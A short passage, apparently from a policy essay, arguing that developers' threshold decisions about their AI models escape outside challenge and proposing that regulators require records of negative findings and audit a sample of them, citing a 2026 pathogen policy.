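Appeals usually protect only the developer. If a company wrongly decides that its model is below a threshold, outsiders may never learn of it, and those who do cannot directly overturn the decision. The Midas Project could only complain publicly and ask officials to act. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by requiring developers to record negative findings and auditing a sample of them, as the 2026 pathogen policy allows for researchers who answer "no".
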